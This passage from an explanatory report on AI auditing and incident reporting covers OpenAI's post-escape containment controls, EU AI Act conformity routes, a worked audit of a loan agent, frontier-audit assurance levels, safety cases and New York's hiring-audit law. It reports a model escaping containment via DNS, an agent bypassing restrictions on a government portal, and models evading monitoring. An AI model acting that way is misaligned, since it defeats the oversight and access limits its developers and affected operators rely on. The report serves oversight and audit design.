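A month earlier, OpenAI had set itself a stricter rule, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Staff who receive a highest-priority alert are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If the September alert had that priority, the response took about five times as long as the rule allowed. When it set the rule, OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored, so the failure came despite a large investment in detection.

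The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It later said the pause began on 20 September, but *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the decision within hours of a disclosure on 25 September. OpenAI may have stopped some work first and widened the pause later.

On 18 November, it published OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its controls from training to release. A detailed Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists the main changes since the July intrusion into Hugging Face's systems and the September escape:

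- Engineers added blocks against the DNS route in two independent layers.
- Frontier training runs without an internet connection, and OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out of the containment.
- If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts security staff and stops the job automatically.
- A central system called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function, and output also stops if Control Room itself becomes unavailable.
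- A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release.

OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run instead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It accepted that such documents could not yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

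OpenAI is describing its own controls here, and a 35-second stop is useful only if someone orders it or the automatic trigger works. Still, the changes address the part that failed. The lender can apply this lesson with little effort by switching off the loan agent once a quarter and timing how long it takes to stop. At one application every 2.4 minutes, a delay of two and a half hours would let about 62 more applications through.

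### How many incidents people report

Nobody has a reliable total of AI incidents. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 in 2024, up 56% from 2023, using a public database that relies largely on news coverage. *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the two companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic model behaviour. The two figures cover different years and different kinds of incident. The database counts events that harmed or nearly harmed someone and became public, whereas the companies' reviews include models bypassing safeguards or trying to evade monitoring.

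Companies also choose much of what becomes public. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that OpenAI was introducing an internal process for raising safety issues. Under its disclosure policy, any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the company's Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreements. This could increase the number of incidents disclosed, but the increase would then partly reflect better reporting.

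Reports can also arrive too late to help the people affected. An OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government statistics portal in June 2026, and the authorities learned of it only in September. The new legal duties would not necessarily cover such cases. Under SB 53, for instance, loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so the September escape would not have qualified on that ground.

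Mandatory reporting has existed for longer in medical devices, but a 2025 study by Babic, Cohen and colleagues of adverse-event reports for about 950 AI-enabled devices concluded that the FDA's reporting system was insufficient for assessing their safety and effectiveness. A report that a device "malfunctioned" is of little use to another hospital if it omits the software version and the kind of patient involved.

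OpenAI's account of the September escape is more useful because it gives the route the model took, the time of each response and the control that failed. Another developer could check its own DNS filtering and shutdown system the same day. A report on the loan agent should likewise name the agent and model versions, the type of document, the number of applicants affected and the check that missed the fault, so that other lenders using the same agent can search their own logs.

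## Auditing the evidence

Nearly all the evidence about the loan agent comes from companies that want the results to look good. The software company wrote the risk management file and ran the tests, and the lender keeps the logs. An auditor compares this evidence with criteria set in advance and reports any differences. How much an outsider can rely on the report depends on what the auditor examined, whom she works for and how much the companies let her see.

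### What to audit, and who does it

An auditor of the management system checks whether the software company has sound procedures and follows them, for example by retesting the agent whenever the supplier changes the language model. An auditor of the product checks whether agent 3.2.1 meets its requirements, such as catching 90% of wrong credit records. An auditor of a decision checks whether the lender used the right facts when it refused a particular applicant.

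A good audit result for a company, its AI agent or one of the agent's decisions is little evidence about the other two. A company with excellent procedures can release a faulty agent, and an agent that reads 99% of tax returns correctly may still have misread a particular loan applicant's. BSI's *Artificial intelligence conformity assessment*, the British edition of a European technical report, covers the assessment of products, services, processes, management systems and organisations. Individual decisions are not on that list, so a lender that wants them checked should ask for this explicitly.

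| Auditor | Usually examines | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own staff | The management system and the product | They judge their own company's work |
| A customer, such as the lender | The product, as far as the contract allows | May lack expertise or bargaining power |
| A certification body | The management system | May never test the agent |
| A notified body | The product and the quality management system, for some high-risk systems | The provider chooses and pays it |
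| A regulator | Any of the three, often after a complaint | May arrive after the harm |

### Conformity assessment under the AI Act

The provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment before placing the system on the market. The two main routes are internal control and assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for this work.

Under internal control, the provider assesses itself. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* lists three checks:

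1. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems.
3. It verifies that the design and development process and the post-market monitoring are consistent with that documentation.

None of these checks requires a new test, so if the documented trial of the loan officers was flawed, the company could complete all three without noticing.

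The type of system determines the route, as European Commission's *Article 43* sets out:

| High-risk system | Route |
|---|---|
| Biometric system, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider chooses either route |
| Biometric system, where it has not | Notified body |
| Other systems in Annex III, including credit assessment | Internal control |
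| AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices | The procedure in that product's own law, with the AI requirements added |

The delay in writing standards therefore affects providers differently. Without harmonised standards or common specifications, a company selling facial recognition must have a notified body assess its system. The software company behind the loan agent does its own assessment whether or not the standards exist, so the delay leaves it with no standard to assess against and still no outside check.

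A notified body examines both the quality management system and the technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it can get full access to the training and test data where relevant, and it can demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it must run adequate tests itself. It can access the model and its parameters only after other reasonable means of checking have failed. After issuing a certificate, it carries out periodic audits, and the provider must tell it about changes that could affect compliance.

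In amendments made in July 2026, the European Parliament and Council extended the assessment of AI in regulated products to the provider's quality management system. Notified bodies that already assess such products must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The new list of designation categories includes a category for agentic AI, but the only Annex III systems it covers are biometric. The software company could hire an outside expert to review the loan agent, but the review would not replace the company's own assessment.

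Self-assessment is quick and cheap, and the provider knows its system best. Notified bodies also have limited capacity. Under the Act, the Commission may extend the notified-body route to other Annex III systems, but it must consider whether these bodies have enough capacity and how well internal control works. To judge internal control, the Commission would need outsiders to recheck a sample of the self-assessments.

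### Standards for auditors and assessments

ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, supplementing ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers. These requirements matter because an auditor with no experience of AI might accept a good test score without asking whether the developers had already seen the test documents. However, even a competent certifier examines only the management system.

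prEN 18285 is the draft closest to the software company's task. According to *AI Conformity assessment framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, it will specify procedures for both conformity routes, mainly for providers of high-risk systems. Work began in October 2024, and Portail Qualité still listed the standard as in development in July 2026. The same list includes ISO/IEC 42007, a planned guide for organisations that design assessment schemes for AI systems.

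### An audit of the loan agent

Suppose the lender hires an auditor in March 2029, a year after the agent went live. She could start with the risk management file and follow one hazard through the evidence:

1. **Hazard.** She chooses the hazard of retrieving another person's credit record. The software company should not choose for her, because it would probably offer its best-documented hazard.
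2. **Control.** The file lists an identity check. She confirms that the released software runs it after every credit search.
3. **Test result.** The file states that the check caught 900 of 1,000 planted mismatches. She repeats some of them and adds 50 of her own, in case the developers tuned the check to the old ones. The file also states that officers missed 180 of 200 planted errors and that the company redesigned their screen. She looks for a successful retest dated before the head of product approved the release on 21 February 2028.
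4. **Log entries.** With one credit search per application, 50,000 applications should have produced 50,000 identity checks. If the log has 49,400, the agent either skipped 600 checks or failed to record them.
5. **Monitoring data.** Staff should have confirmed about 90 mismatches that the check caught during the year. If they confirmed only 20, the search may have improved or the check may have got worse. She asks whether anyone noticed and what they did.

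She then works in the opposite direction, tracing a randomly chosen decision back to the release. She picks the decision from the lender's register of applications, because a sample from the agent's log would miss any application the agent didn't record.

If she draws the application from 14 March 2028, she first looks for the officer's decision and all 12 steps with their links. She checks that the entries match the root that the timestamp authority signed. The entries name agent 3.2.1 and language model 2028-01-20, so she looks up that release and compares the hashes of its files. The approval covers personal loans only, so she checks that the applicant asked for a personal loan. Finally, she confirms that the test report attached to the approval is for the same agent and model versions.

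An auditor can work much faster if she can search the records. Ojewale and colleagues recommend structured formats that auditors can query, with defined access permissions.

### What 59 decisions can show

Before drawing the sample, the auditor has to define "fully traceable". She could count a decision as untraceable if any link in the chain is missing, even if staff could guess what happened. If she then draws 59 decisions at random and all are fully traceable, the zero-failure formula from robustness testing gives:

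0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485

This is below 5%, so she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of decisions are untraceable. At half an hour each, the work would take about four days.

Even with this result, almost 2,500 decisions a year could be untraceable. To bring the limit down to 1%, she would need 299 decisions without a failure. If one of the 59 is untraceable, she can claim only that the rate is below about 7.8%. To allow for one failure and still claim a rate below 5%, she would have had to plan for 93 decisions from the start.

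A random sample is also likely to miss rare problems. The search returns the wrong record in 0.2% of applications, so a sample of 59 decisions has only an 11% chance of including such an error. She should draw another sample from complaints, overrides and failed identity checks, and report its results separately because it does not represent all applications.

All 59 decisions could be fully traceable and still include wrongful refusals. To find them, she has to read the documents and form her own view of the income and the credit record before looking at the agent's recommendation.

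### What access allows an auditor to find

The auditor could follow the whole chain only because the companies let her see their files, software and logs. With less access, she would have to leave more of it unchecked:

| Access | What she could find | What she could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | No record that the company retested the officers | A retest that the company reported but never ran |
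| Queries to the agent as well | The identity check catches only 60% of her own planted mismatches | The lender runs a different version from the one she tested |
| Internal access: software, logs and staff | The log has 600 fewer identity checks than it should | Evidence that someone destroyed or never recorded |

An auditor can get direct evidence of how the agent behaves by querying it, but the company could prepare a special version for the audit. To check for this, an auditor with internal access can compare the hash of the version she tested with the hash of the version in use. She can also ask loan officers how they work in practice, which may differ from the procedure in the instructions.

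The language model's supplier will probably give the auditor less access than the software company does. She can still query the model through its interface, but she may have to rely on the supplier's account of its training data. She should note this in her report next to any conclusion that depends on that account.

### A proposal for auditing frontier AI companies

The companies that train the most capable models would be much harder to audit. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors use confidential information to verify these companies' safety and security claims. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI.

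Proponents of auditing the whole company argue that an auditor can assess one product correctly and still misjudge the company's overall risk. A company's public chatbot may be well controlled while an internal model has wider permissions and weaker safeguards. Engineers may change a filter or add a tool after the audit. Components that are safe on their own may be dangerous in combination. A company may also protect customer accounts well but leave the model's weights easy to steal.

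The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit supports:

| Level | Length and access | What auditors can detect | What they can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
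| AAL-2 | Months; partial access to systems, samples of logs, staff interviews | Negligence; favourable test results that the company picked out | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to models and records, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Sophisticated deception involving collusion or compromised monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
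| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier companies and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. They describe the cost estimates as very uncertain.

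The distinction between the levels is the most useful part of the proposal, because "no evidence of dangerous capabilities" means little unless readers know whether the auditors spent three weeks sending queries or three years with full access. At AAL-1, auditors largely accept the company's statements without verifying them, and such a review would not count as an audit in some other industries.

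Some contributors work for organisations that already assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could gain from a larger market for audits. Their argument may still be right, but governments should get independent cost estimates before making such audits compulsory.

Even the cheapest level would be too expensive for the loan agent. At $300,000, it would cost $6 for each of a year's 50,000 applications. The software company could still adopt the idea that an audit's conclusions should lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. If the report names language model 2028-01-20, the lender should stop relying on the report when the supplier replaces that version, at least until someone has checked the new one.

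### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Auditors at AAL-2 would check most or all of a company's safety case, and at AAL-3 they would directly verify everything important in it.

For the loan agent, one branch could look like this:

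| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Wrong credit records cause at most two wrongful refusals a year | Calculation from the four claims below: 1.5 a year |
| The search returns about 100 wrong records a year | A count from past applications |
| The identity check catches 90% of them | 1,000 planted mismatches |
| The model misses 30% of the rest | A test on the same kind of record |
| The loan officer misses half of those | A trial with raw files |

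The main claim is false, even though every claim has evidence and the arithmetic is correct. The officers in that trial saw no recommendation. With their measured miss rate of 90%, the figure is 2.7 a year. An auditor who checked only that each claim linked to a document would approve the case.

A safety case can also be wrong because its author left something out. The claims above cover applicants who lose loans because of someone else's debts, but not that other person, whose debts appear on an officer's screen. The argument also wouldn't support using the agent for mortgages, where applicants and documents may differ.

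To find such errors, the auditor has to look for evidence against the argument. She can ask how the conditions of each test differed from daily work, whether one failure makes another more likely, and what result would have led the company to withdraw the claim. If nobody can answer the last question, the company probably wrote the case to justify a release it had already decided on.

The format still has advantages over separate test reports. The reader can see which figure depends on the officers and replace 50% with 90%. With only the test reports, she might never learn that the company had relied on that trial.

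### What happened in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test those tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing each group's selection rate by the highest group's selection rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, although this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with the audit requirement.

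The audits were hard to find. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published by early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report found that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants. Some of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap doesn't show how many employers broke it. An earlier search, *Null Compliance* (2024), found only 13 reports. Its title refers to this uncertainty, which arises because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool.

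In those 13 reports, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. This could mean the tools were fair, but employers with worse results may have been less willing to publish. Missing data could also change the ratios. In the example above, suppose another 20 rejected applicants were women who did not state their sex. The selection rate for women would then be 40 / 120 ≈ 33%, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide results below 0.8.

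The researchers also had trouble preserving the audits. Some employers or auditors overwrote old reports by posting new ones at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers could verify their data, so they had to leave it out. A central archive would have been an easy improvement to a law meant to create public evidence.

The city's enforcement did little to make up for these problems. The State Comptroller reviewed it in December 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one compliance issue in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential issues in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of those about automated hiring tools never reached the responsible department.

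The city had written a workbook for enforcing the law, but the officials did not use it or consult the city's technology office. They agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

New York's experience with Local Law 144 is good evidence that requiring audits is not enough, particularly when employers decide whether the law applies to them and officials rarely find violations. It is weaker evidence against audits in general, because the law requires only a narrow set of statistics and sets no pass mark. These studies examined audits and enforcement rather than hiring itself, so they can't show whether the law made hiring fairer.

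### Applying the AI Act to real systems

There is less evidence about AI Act assessments because no provider has yet had to complete one for a high-risk system. Buscemi and colleagues used an automotive system to illustrate their list of checks. One case can show that assessors can apply the list to a real product, but not how many faults they would miss or whether a second team would reach the same verdict.

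The list also relies on tests much more in some areas than in others. Five of its seven checks for technical robustness and safety are tests, but none of the seven for human agency and oversight is.

Outside reviewers can find faults in a company's safeguards. In October 2026, METR reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring and found gaps in coverage.

### Objections to audits

An auditor who depends on a company for her next contract has a reason to be lenient. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) notes that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies under contract with the providers they assess. Annex VII offers some protection by requiring the provider to declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body. The provider therefore can't run two assessments and use the better result, but it can still start with the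 body it expects to be most lenient.

Brundage and colleagues propose disclosing financial ties, standardising contracts and making people wait before they move between a company and its auditor. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor. These measures would reduce the conflict of interest, though a fund that paid auditors would also need independent management. For the loan agent, the Act's alternative to a paid auditor is self-assessment by the software company, which is even less independent. The lender could improve on both arrangements by choosing the auditor and negotiating the fee into the price of the agent.

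Even honest auditors can disagree about the same evidence when the criteria are vague, such as a law that requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness. The usual solution is for the provider to turn the word into a measurable requirement before testing. This helps, but the auditor then checks the provider against a limit the provider chose, so she should also report how the provider justified it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own metrics and criteria. That would make it harder for providers to choose easy tests, but it would also make audits harder to compare unless auditors agreed on common methods.

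Checklists can reward companies for producing documents instead of reducing harm. A company that knows the auditor will ask for a training record will have one ready, whether or not the officers learned anything. Random decisions and planted errors are harder to prepare for, because the company doesn't know which cases the auditor will use. The auditor still needs a checklist so she doesn't forget a hazard. But she should tick only the items she has tested or traced, and her report should state which ones she checked only on paper.

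Companies also have good reasons to keep some evidence secret. The loan agent's logs contain details of people's debts, and a description of its defences could help a fraudster. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices, and allowing only part of the audit team to see the most sensitive files. OpenMined, a software project, has worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute to test a way to run evaluations without either side revealing its secrets to the other. So far, those tests have covered only small systems that were not in real use.

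Even if the auditor sees everything, the public has to trust her summary. Brundage and colleagues want a body that supervises auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. They also say auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. For example, if the software company refused to show its retest of the loan officers, the auditor should report the 50% miss rate as unproven.

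The refused applicant would probably never see the full audit report, but her lawyer could check the log entries for her application against that day's signed root.
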